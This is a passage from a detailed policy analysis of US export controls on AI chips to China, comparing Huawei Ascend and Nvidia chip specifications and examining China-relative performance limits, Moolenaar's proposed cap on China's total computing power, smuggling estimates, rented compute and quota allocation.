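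Many of the dies also fail. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimeters work. The share of working dies of any other size is then:

yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

About 18 percent of dies would work at 665 square millimeters, the size of a 910C die, compared with about 35 percent at 400 square millimeters, the size of a 950 die. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get roughly three times as many working dies per wafer. This may be why Huawei accepted a lower TPP in its newer chip.

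Memory has limited China's AI chip production more than die manufacturing has. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that SMIC could soon make dies for millions of chips a year, but that China would run out of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. They noted that in trade talks China had asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026.

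Wafers may now be in short supply as well. The Maybank analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed said that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity. But SMIC also makes phone chips and many other products, so its high utilization does not prove that Huawei has more memory than dies.

### Who would make the yearly finding

Both the letter and the SCALE Act rely on the intelligence agencies for the yearly assessment, and the letter calls for at least medium confidence. In US intelligence reports, medium (or "moderate") confidence generally means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. The letter does not specify what BIS should do if the agencies have only low confidence.

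They could probably be confident about a chip's performance, since they could get one and test it. Output is much harder to estimate. On ChinaTalk, McGuire called it generous to assume that 30 percent of dies work, 75 percent of those survive packaging, and half of the relevant capacity goes to AI chips. He thought the figures could also be 10, 50 and 25 percent. If SMIC had wafer space for 1,000 dies, about 113 would end up in finished AI chips under the generous assumptions, nine times as many as the roughly 13 under the others.

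The agencies would not need an exact count to choose the reference chip, though. If the threshold were 100,000 chips a year, Epoch AI's estimates for the 950PR and the 950DT could both be 50% too high and both chips would still qualify. The agencies would need a much better count to enforce Moolenaar's cap on China's total computing power. They would also need to know where the dies and memory came from, which Huawei has a strong reason to hide when its suppliers have broken export rules.

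### Who would gain from a wrong answer

Nvidia would gain if officials overrated Chinese chips, because the limit would rise. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that a standard of "slightly better than the best Chinese chip" had created a "perverse" incentive to overhype what China can make. The podcast was responding to a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire has a stake in the debate too, since he favors strict controls, but the incentive exists regardless of his views.

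Moolenaar's cap on total computing power would reduce Nvidia's incentive to exaggerate Huawei's output. If Nvidia persuaded officials that Huawei was making millions of chips, those chips would count toward the cap and leave less room for Nvidia's. Nvidia would do best if officials believed that China made a very good chip in numbers just large enough for it to qualify as the reference.

Huawei wants customers to believe that its chips are excellent, but under a China-relative limit, claiming higher performance could allow Nvidia to sell better chips in China. Huawei might therefore publish fewer specifications, or delay volume production of a chip until after the yearly assessment. But a delay would reduce Huawei's sales, so it would probably accept only a short one.

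The Chinese government has more to gain from exaggeration. A higher American limit gives it more choices and has little downside, because it can stop unwanted imports at the border, as it has done with the H200. McGuire says that Beijing already tries to persuade the West that export controls are failing. He also suspects that Chinese officials give their own leaders an optimistic picture. If he is right, even genuine internal reports stolen by American spies could contain inflated numbers.

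American officials also have an interest in the estimates. Commerce's low figure for 2025 made export controls look effective, and the White House's high figure for 2026 helped justify selling the H200. The same administration gave both figures, about six months apart. Under the SCALE Act, the director of national intelligence would share responsibility for the report, but this would help only if that office could publish its own estimate when it disagreed with Commerce.

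## Turning the reference chip into numerical limits

Once Commerce had chosen a reference chip, it would apply the same formula to each measure of performance:

limit = reference value × (1 + margin)

The SCALE Act caps the margin at 10 percent, or 0.10. Phillips-Robins and Tan's plan in AI Frontiers amounts to a margin of zero. A rule that kept American chips behind the reference chip would have a negative margin.

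In the August letter published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar listed four measures: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. He did not say whether a chip would have to stay within all four limits or just one, and for the H20 that matters more than a few percentage points of margin.

### The chips on paper

The table compares three Nvidia chips with the three Huawei chips that could serve as the reference. Nvidia planned the B30A as a version of its Blackwell chips for China, but President Trump declined to approve it in 2025, so its figures are estimates. The interconnect figures are totals for traffic in both directions.

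| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 900 | 3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | 19 |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | 30,000 | 4,000 | Not known | At least 35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3,200 | 784 | 9 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10 |

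Sources differ slightly on the 910C's TPP. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Huawei's chips for scientific computing, gives each of its two dies a peak of 378.9 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes the TPP about 12,100. The table uses 12,000, which fits the H200's 32 percent lead over the 910C reported in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by Khan, Burga and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The 910C's memory and interconnect figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

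The table's figures for the 950 chips come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech given at a Huawei conference before either chip was on sale. The products that followed are slower than announced. Huawei rates a server with eight 950DTs at 3,400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 425 trillion per chip, for a TPP of 6,800. Its figures for a cabinet with 64 of these chips give a TPP of 7,350 per chip. The first card with a 950PR has a TPP of about 6,200 and a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*.

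These differences are bigger than the margin. With the 950DT as the reference and a 10 percent margin, the TPP limit would be about 7,500 if Commerce used the figure for the server and 8,800 if it used the figure from the speech. Commerce would have to specify which product counts, or buy one and test it.

The B30A's TPP is also uncertain because estimates depend on the source and the bit length used. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put it at 30,000, based on reports that the chip would have half the performance of the B300, then Nvidia's best. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists a slightly lower speed for the B300, which would make the B30A's TPP 27,000. Both figures count operations on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, the B30A's TPP would be only about 20,000, because the B300 is about three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. TPP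 stays the same if halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed, as it usually does, but rises if the speed more than doubles.

### Four margins with the 910C as the reference

The next table applies the formula to the 910C at margins from 10 percent behind to 50 percent ahead. The last two columns show which of the three Nvidia chips would be legal to sell under each version of the rule.

| Margin | TPP limit | Memory limit (GB/s) | Interconnect limit (GB/s) | Density limit | Within all four limits | Within at least one |
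|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 10,800 | 2,880 | 706 | 8.1 | None | H20 |
| 0 | 12,000 | 3,200 | 784 | 9.0 | None | H20 |
| +10% | 13,200 | 3,520 | 862 | 9.9 | None | H20 |
| +50% | 18,000 | 4,800 | 1,176 | 13.5 | H20 | H20, H200, B30A |

The H20's memory is 25 percent faster than the 910C's, and its connections to other chips are about 15 percent faster. If a chip had to meet every limit, the H20 would qualify only with a margin of at least 25 percent. Nvidia could bring it within a 10 percent margin by slowing the memory by 12 percent and the connections by 4 percent, but that would make it worse at inference, its main use.

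The H200 would pass a TPP limit set 32 percent above the 910C's level and a memory limit set exactly 50 percent above it. It would still fail on performance density, which is more than twice the 910C's. TSMC's newer processes fit more transistors into each square millimeter than the older ones used for Huawei's chips, so an Nvidia chip can exceed a density limit even when it is slower overall.

If Nvidia slowed the H200 to meet the density limit of 9.9, the chip's TPP could be at most about 8,100, because its die has an area of about 814 square millimeters. That would make it a third slower than the 910C, although the rule was supposed to let Nvidia sell a chip 10 percent better than the 910C. Nvidia could get back to a TPP of 13,200 by spreading the work over 1,330 square millimeters of silicon, as Huawei does, but the chip would cost more to make. Moolenaar's cap on total computing power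 already limits what buyers could gain by combining many small chips, so a China-relative limit would probably work better without a density test.

A rule that required a chip to pass on only one measure would be easy to get around. At a 10 percent margin, Nvidia could fit a B300 with memory running at 3,500 GB/s and sell China a chip with more than four times the 910C's processing power. At a 25 percent margin, the B30A would qualify on memory bandwidth without a redesign, although its TPP is two and a half times the 910C's.

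A China-relative rule could sensibly require a chip to meet both its TPP limit and its memory limit, as the January 2026 rule does, but with a 10 percent margin this requirement would ban the H20. If Congress wanted to keep the H20 legal, it could set a higher margin for memory than for TPP. Chinese companies would then get better chips for inference, and Congress would have to decide whether it was less worried about that than about their getting better chips for training.

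### Existing limits in the same terms

Under the formula, the existing license threshold of 4,800 TPP is equivalent to a margin of −60 percent, because it is 40 percent of the 910C's TPP. The threshold is just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

*Ascend to Science* puts the TPP of Huawei's earlier 910B at about 4,700, so the threshold was once almost level with Huawei's chip. The gap widened when Huawei put two dies in one package to make the 910C and the threshold stayed the same.

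The January rule's ceiling of 21,000 is 75 percent above the 910C and more than 160 percent above the 950 chips. American policy has therefore moved from a limit far below Huawei's best chip to one far above it, though sales above the lower threshold still need a license.

### Rolling the limit forward

Basing the limits on Huawei's newest chips would lower some and raise others. If the 950DT replaced the 910C as the reference, with a 10 percent margin, the TPP limit would fall by a third, but the memory limit would rise by a quarter and the interconnect limit would rise from 862 to 2,200 GB/s. The H20 would then meet all four limits.

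Under the wording of Moolenaar's letter, the TPP limit would fall as soon as the 910C stopped counting as a chip that China makes at scale. Under the SCALE Act it would probably stay at 13,200, so Commerce could combine the 910C's TPP with the 950DT's memory and interconnect speeds. An American chip that reached all three limits would be better than any chip in Huawei's current range, with 65 percent more TPP than the 950DT. To avoid this, Congress could require that every limit come from the same reference chip, even if that lowered some of them.

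The 950's interconnect figure of 2,000 GB/s also needs care. Epoch AI points out that this is the maximum rate at which each chip can move data into and out of a shared network. Two chips at opposite ends of Huawei's largest system may exchange data much more slowly, whereas all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed at once. A limit of 2,200 GB/s would be higher than the 1,800 GB/s that Nvidia advertises for its Blackwell chips, so it would restrict very little. Officials would also have to check that both companies' figures count the same directions of traffic, since some published figures count only one direction and are half as large.

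If Huawei keeps doubling its chips' computing power as Xu promised in his roadmap, the 960, due in 2027, will have a TPP of about 16,000 and the 970 about 32,000. The 970 is due in late 2028, so it would probably not be available in volume until 2029.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to reach about 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's 950 on 4-bit numbers, which implies a TPP of roughly 140,000. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Rubin Ultra, an improved version expected in 2028, works out to a TPP of 152,000, although the figure could be almost twice as high. The table compares these chips with the best chip that an American company could sell to China at a 10 percent margin.

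| Year | Reference chip | TPP limit | Nvidia's best chip | Its TPP | Nvidia's best ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 910C | 13,200 | B300 | 54,000 | 4 |
| 2026, if the 910C still counts | 910C | 13,200 | Rubin | 140,000 | 11 |
| 2026, if it does not | 950 | 8,800 | Rubin | 140,000 | 16 |
| 2027 | 960 | 17,600 | Rubin | 140,000 | 8 |
| 2028 | 960 | 17,600 | Rubin Ultra | 152,000 | 9 |

The permitted chip would fall much further behind Nvidia's best in 2026, then catch up somewhat in 2027, whereas earlier forecasts had the gap only growing. In 2025 McGuire told ChinaTalk that Nvidia's best chip in late 2027 would be 26 times as fast as Huawei's, and he lowered the figure to 17 in his December study. Both forecasts relied on the companies' release dates at the time. Since then Huawei has brought its 960DT forward, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have been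 delayed to 2028. If those dates hold, Nvidia's best chip in 2027 will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's, still nearly twice the fivefold gap McGuire found in 2025.

Nvidia's lead is smaller in memory bandwidth. Its best chip, Rubin, has 22,000 GB/s. If the 960 doubles the 950DT's bandwidth, as Xu promised, the limit would be 8,800 GB/s. Rubin would then have two and a half times the permitted bandwidth, compared with eight times the permitted TPP.

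Huawei may not keep to its roadmap. Epoch AI expects little help from better manufacturing, since the 960 will use the same process as the 950 and the 970's process will probably fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain has to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package, and both make defects more costly. Adding silicon in these ways would also keep Huawei's performance density low. If the 960 doubles its computing power by doubling its silicon, its density will still be about 10, and the H200 will still exceed the density limit after it has met the limits on TPP and memory.

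If Huawei delivers the 970 in volume, a China-relative limit will become looser than the present rule. A 10 percent margin over the 970 gives a TPP limit of 35,200, well above the January ceiling of 21,000 and high enough to allow exports of the B30A. Until then, the China-relative limit would be stricter. Members of Congress who support the idea because it would block the H200 can expect it to allow much better chips by about 2029.

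### Software and reliability

All these limits compare chips by their theoretical peak performance. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, although its TPP is 76 percent of the H100's. McGuire reports this finding second-hand without describing the test, and in one place he names the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, as the comparison chip.

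If the 60 percent figure is right, the 910C performs like an Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 9,500. An Nvidia chip with the same rated TPP as the 910C would then be about 27 percent better in use, and one at the SCALE Act's limit would be almost 40 percent better. To allow chips only 10 percent better in use, Commerce would have to set the margin at about −13 percent, which would put the limit below the 910C's own rated TPP.

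Huawei's own results are more favorable. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, reports tests of DeepSeek's R1 model on Huawei's system of 384 linked chips. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Relative to the chip's theoretical speed, that was better than published results for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. But Zuo and colleagues did not run the Nvidia chips themselves, and they had tuned Huawei's software closely to this one model. Their results suggest that experts can get close to the chip's theoretical performance on some tasks, but ordinary customers may not be able to.

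*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes what such a customer might face. Yu set out to run two large models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips, one to grade the answers of other AI models and one to answer questions about images. To get them to work, Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of the software that connects Huawei's chips to a standard program for running models. Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the chips faster, because they caused crashes or wrong results. Under heavy use, the chips repeatedly had faults that stopped the program and forced a restart.

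Both models eventually ran correctly, and the image model scored at least as well as it had with its original software. Yu did not time the same work on Nvidia chips, so the study provides no percentage to subtract from Huawei's TPP. It does document staff time spent and hours lost that none of Moolenaar's four measures would count.

Software can matter far more than a 10 percent margin. Epoch AI cites a test in which each chip in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software could improve too. Xu promised to publish most of its code by the end of 2025 and said the 950 would be easier to program than earlier chips. If better software makes Ascend chips more useful without changing their TPP, a China-relative limit will not rise, and the American chips it allows will become less attractive to Chinese buyers.

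Commerce could base the limit on test results instead of specifications. But the results would depend on which model officials chose and how hard they worked on the software, and Nvidia could not know while designing a chip whether it would pass. It would be more practical to keep specifications in the rule and use tests to choose the margin. If officials found that Huawei's chips reach a much smaller share of their peak performance than Nvidia's do, they could justify a negative margin.

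### Memory capacity and number formats

Moolenaar's measures also leave out memory capacity. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and about 40 percent more memory bandwidth, but according to Khan and colleagues, Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance. They explain that the H200's larger memory lets it serve more users at once on some models. A China-relative rule could easily add a limit on memory capacity, which the January rule lacks.

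TPP also understates how useful the 950 chips are to some customers. The 910C cannot use the 4-bit format, so its highest rate is about 1,500 trillion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers. The roadmap lists a rate of 2,000 trillion for the 950, on 4-bit numbers. A company whose model works well with 4-bit numbers would therefore get a third more operations per second from the 950 than from the 910C, even though the 950's TPP is a third lower. If such models become common, a falling TPP limit will no longer mean that Chinese chips have become less useful.

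### Price and energy

Chinese buyers also care about performance per dollar. Khan and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the H200 offers 16 percent more processing per dollar than the 910C and 32 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar. These advantages are smaller than those on the specification sheet because the H200 costs more. If Nvidia added the government's 25 percent charge to the price, the H200 would offer about 7 percent less processing per dollar than the 910C but about 6 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar.

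Newer chips show the same split between arithmetic and memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 delivers over three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips deliver the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly runs finished models might find the 950DT a reasonable purchase, although it has half the B300's memory bandwidth.

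Huawei's chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. The Institute for Progress calculated that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much processing per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. It also noted that China can generate several times as much electricity as the United States, so the extra power use may be tolerable.

How the 950PR compares with a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, depends on the task. TrendForce reported that the first 950PR card draws 600 watts, about one and a half times as much as the H20. Per watt, the card does about 75 percent more arithmetic than the H20, but the H20 moves about four times as much data to and from memory.

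Price matters for the United States as well, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese company could match a B300 training cluster by linking about twice as many B30As, for only about 20 percent more in total. Khan and colleagues put the extra cost at about 50 percent with H200s. A limit on each chip's performance can make computing power more expensive for China, but a buyer with enough money can still get as much as sellers will supply.

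## Capping the total computing power sold

A limit on each chip's performance does not limit the total computing power China can buy, because developers can link slower chips together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 systems, lists xAI's Colossus as the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 chips. If each of those chips was as fast as an H200, a Chinese company could get the same processing power from about 240,000 chips at the SCALE Act's limit, with the 910C as the reference. The company would spend more on electricity and networking and lose some speed because more chips would have to exchange data.

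Moolenaar called this danger "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" in the August letter published by the House Select Committee on China. He complained that the Biden administration had focused too much on particular kinds of chips and too little on total computing power.

### The 10 percent cap

Moolenaar proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. BIS would judge each license application partly by how much the chips would add to China's total.

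He was less clear about what belongs in that total. In one passage he wrote of the computing power that a nation "possesses", which includes every working chip, whatever year it arrived. In another he described China's total as its own chip production plus the chips sold to it, which could mean only the chips added each year.

Whether the cap applies to China's total stock of computing power or to its yearly additions could determine whether any sales are legal. Suppose the cap is 10% of the US figure, the United States starts the year with 100 units of computing power and adds 50, and China starts with 12 and makes 3. A cap on the stock would allow China 15 units at the end of the year, which it would already have without imports. A cap on yearly additions would allow it 5 new units, so it could import 2.

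Under the SCALE Act, officials would count chips already installed toward the cap. That makes more sense than capping only new sales, because old chips stay useful. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

For a cap on the stock, the sum is:

permitted exports = 10% of US compute − Chinese compute from all sources

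"All sources" means chips that China made, bought legally or smuggled in. In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that the United States had between 9 and 12 times as much computing power as China. If it has 12 times as much, China is at about 8.3 percent of the American level, and American companies could sell it chips that add another 1.7 percent before it reaches the 10 percent cap. If it has 9 times as much, China is at about 11.1 percent, which is already over the cap, and they could sell it nothing.

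Small errors in estimating China's computing power can greatly change the permitted amount, because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. If officials using the 12 to 1 ratio had underestimated China's computing power by a sixth, the correct amount would be zero, and if China had 20 percent less than they thought, it would be twice what they had calculated.

The cap would rise as American companies built data centers. For every ten units of computing power the United States added, China could have one more. The performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A country over the cap could fall back under it fairly soon if the American total kept growing at a similar pace and the country's own supply grew slowly.

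Moolenaar did not name a unit for aggregate compute in the letter. TPP is the obvious choice, but it would favor chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic. If the cap allowed 6.3 billion TPP and the per-chip limit allowed both the H200 and the H20, Nvidia could sell China either 400,000 H200s or 2.6 million H20s. The H20s would have five and a half times as much total memory bandwidth, which would make them far more useful for serving finished models. Officials could avoid this by capping total memory bandwidth as well.

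### The newest estimates

In October 2026, Epoch AI released a tool that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. On those figures, China would have about 14 percent as much computing power as the United States, well over Moolenaar's cap.

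The count has to weight chips by performance. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had given a very different count. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to 何, Epoch AI had put the American share at about 75 percent at that time, so the American lead would be about 15 to 1. But the figure for China leaves out smuggled chips.

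In the autumn, two other organizations published estimates of the American lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, uses a lead of 9:1. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, compares chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It forecasts that strict enforcement would raise the American lead from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027.

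| Source | What it compares | US lead | China's compute as a share of America's | Room under a 10% cap, as a share of US compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Known large systems | 5 to 1 | 20% | None |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled chips | 15 to 1 | 7% | 3% |
| AI Frontiers, April 2026 | Total stock, weighted by performance | 9 to 1 to 12 to 1 | 8–11% | None to 1.7% |
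| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips delivered since 2022, by country | 7 to 1 | 14% | None |
| Parrack, October 2026 | Total AI compute | 9 to 1 | 11% | None |
| Rhodium Group, without strict enforcement | US installed base against all compute available to Chinese firms | 6 to 1 | 17% | None |
| Rhodium Group, 2027 with strict enforcement | The same | 12 to 1 | 8% | 1.7% |

All the autumn estimates of the current balance put China above 10 percent, so Moolenaar's original cap would probably block every sale today. Rhodium Group's 12 to 1 forecast would leave room for some sales, but it assumes that Washington has withdrawn the H200 licenses and stopped smuggling and unapproved rentals.

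The SCALE Act's 5 percent cap would require a lead of 20 to 1. Even in Rhodium Group's most favorable scenario for the United States, with strict enforcement and weak growth in Chinese chip production, the lead reaches only 17 to 1 in 2030.

### Smuggled, stored and aging chips

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so an H200, which has the same TPP, counts as about one.

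Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. It also looked at the market inside China, counting sellers and the volumes they handled. Every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and find a buyer, so the two methods should give similar totals. The results overlap substantially, but the range is still wide.

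Whether American companies could sell anything depends on where in that range the true figure falls. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, China has about 1.3 million from other sources. If that 1.3 million is 5 percent of the world's computing power, as in Epoch AI's ownership count, the world had about 26 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the United States had about 20 million. Moolenaar's cap would then be about 2 million.

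| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Share of US compute | Room under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | 7% | 0.7 million |
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 10% | None |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 15% | None; 0.9 million over |

These sums are approximate because they combine rounded figures, but they show why Epoch AI's ownership count gives a lead of 15 to 1 while other estimates are closer to 10 to 1.

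Trade records provide another check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

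Under a cap, each smuggled chip in the official count would displace a legal one, so Nvidia would gain by preventing smuggling, but also by persuading officials that there was little of it.

A cap would also need a rule for when to count chips in storage. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 amount to about 3 percent of the American total at the end of 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If officials counted them on arrival, the chips would use up room under the cap before anyone had run a model on them. If officials waited until companies installed the chips, BIS might approve more sales in the meantime and later find that China had exceeded the cap.

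Officials would also have to decide when an old chip stops counting toward the total. This decision would have little effect on the worldwide total, because sales have grown so fast. If sales doubled every nine months, chips more than three years old would provide only about 6 percent of the computing power ever sold. This is partly why Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database goes back only to 2022 for Nvidia and 2024 for some other companies.

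Old chips probably make up a larger share of China's stock than of America's, since export controls have slowed China's purchases of new ones. Chinese companies also have more reason to keep old chips running. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that American data centers are already retiring H200s. If officials stopped counting chips after, say, three years, they might leave out many that Chinese developers still use and allow more new sales than the cap should.

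### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese developers can train models on chips in other countries by renting time on them over the internet. Moolenaar wanted to allow this, but only on chips that American companies could also sell to China. He argued in the letter that Chinese customers would stay on American technology and that American chipmakers would still earn money by selling to the cloud companies. The cloud companies could also check who their customers were, log each job, and turn away military users and anyone trying to train the most advanced models.

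A performance limit on rented chips has the same weakness as one on sold chips, because a customer can rent more of them. In the letter, Moolenaar counted only Chinese production and chips sold into China toward China's total, so rentals would not have counted toward the cap. He changed this in the SCALE Act by including chips that Chinese companies can legally rent. Officials would still have to decide whether that meant the chips these companies use or all the chips they are allowed to use, which could be far more.

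Officials would also have to avoid counting a chip twice. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, and Chinese companies rent 2 of the American units. Counting those 2 units as China's instead of America's gives 98 to 12, which reduces the US lead from 10 to 1 to about 8 to 1. A chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would be in neither country's total if officials counted by location, but it would be in China's if they counted by user.

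BIS's November 2026 rule should provide some of the missing information, because it requires licenses for chips going to overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share work over a network. The rule also applies if an owner starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

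The records will still have gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see in online shops and on social media. These can use many chips, and a count of all Chinese computing power would have to include them. The rule also applies to data centers overseas, not to chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. A hundred unconnected data centers could each stay just below the threshold while together supplying the equivalent of about 76,000 H200s.

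Tang and Tran describe a similar problem with any threshold for rentals. Some members of their working group thought that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need to set the threshold ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare activity across accounts, and more universities and startups with no connection to China would face checks. Other members thought regulators could still leave ordinary users alone, because training the most advanced models takes far more computing power than typical research.

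Some providers may also hide who their customers are. Rhodium Group reports that in November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

A regulator can enforce a cap more easily on rented chips than on sold ones. If China's total rises above 10 percent, a cloud company can cut off its Chinese customers, whereas chips already in China will keep working for years. Cloud companies also measure each customer's use for billing. But tighter rules on renting could push Chinese companies to buy or smuggle chips instead, as Tang and Tran warn, and those chips are harder to count.

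Rhodium Group examined a policy that, like Moolenaar's, would direct Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. Under that policy, the American lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes. Moolenaar's cap would therefore have to block most of the access such a policy is meant to provide.

### Two looser caps

Phillips-Robins and Tan's target of 8 or 9 to 1 would let China have between 11.1 and 12.5 percent as much computing power as the United States. If the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 2 million, the target would have allowed China about 200,000 to 500,000 more. At Epoch AI's latest ratio of about 7 to 1, even this target would allow no sales. They chose the target in April, and the newer, lower ratio shows that a new estimate can quickly overturn such a plan.

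BIS's January 2026 rule instead caps sales of each product to China at 50 percent of the number sold for use in the United States, so the H200 has its own limit. That limit does not depend on how many chips Huawei makes or how many smugglers bring into China.

Estimates of how many chips the cap allows vary. CNAS (2026) estimates almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, while *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) puts the figure at up to a million chips. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* (McGuire) starts from about 2 million H200s sold in the United States, which gives 1 million for China. McGuire adds that the older H100 might qualify for another million, which would bring the total to 2 million, the same as the figure in AI Frontiers.

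Phillips-Robins and Tan call this a 2 to 1 ratio and consider it too generous, but it isn't comparable with their own target. American companies also buy Blackwell chips and processors from Google and Amazon, which don't count in calculating China's half, so the overall American lead would stay well above 2 to 1. With the same end-of-2025 totals, a million H200s would raise China's computing power from 10 percent to 15 percent of the American total, a US lead of between 6 and 7 to 1. Two million would reduce the lead to 5 to 1.

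The 50 percent rule could allow far more sales to China if the government applied it to newer chips. McGuire calculated that a cap at half the American sales of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, could let China buy 2.5 million in 2027.

The January rule is much easier to administer than a cap on total computing power. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold in the United States, and BIS can check the figure without intelligence on Chinese factories. But the exporter itself certifies that it has stayed within the limit, and the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the limit at any time, as CNAS notes. Even if Congress added a cap on the total, BIS could keep the 50 percent limit as a backstop, because the limit would still work in years when the agencies could not agree on how much computing power China had.

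### Dividing a small quota

A cap on each product also avoids having to divide a single cap among sellers, a problem that Moolenaar left open. Under the January rule, Nvidia's H200 sales do not reduce the number of MI325X chips that AMD may sell, but they would under a single cap on the total computing power sold to China. If that cap included rentals, cloud companies would also compete with chipmakers for a share of it.

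Competition for room under the cap could be fierce. If smuggling was at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the 10 percent cap would have left room for about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. Moolenaar said in the letter that American buyers should come first, but he did not say how BIS should choose between two American sellers.

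BIS could fill the quota in the order applications arrive, but that would favor Nvidia, which has the most customers and could apply for the whole quota on the first day. Dividing the quota according to past sales would also favor Nvidia and leave little for a new company. An auction would let any seller bid, and the government would collect much of the extra profit that scarcity creates. Moolenaar expects Chinese buyers to pay far above the market price, so that profit could be large.

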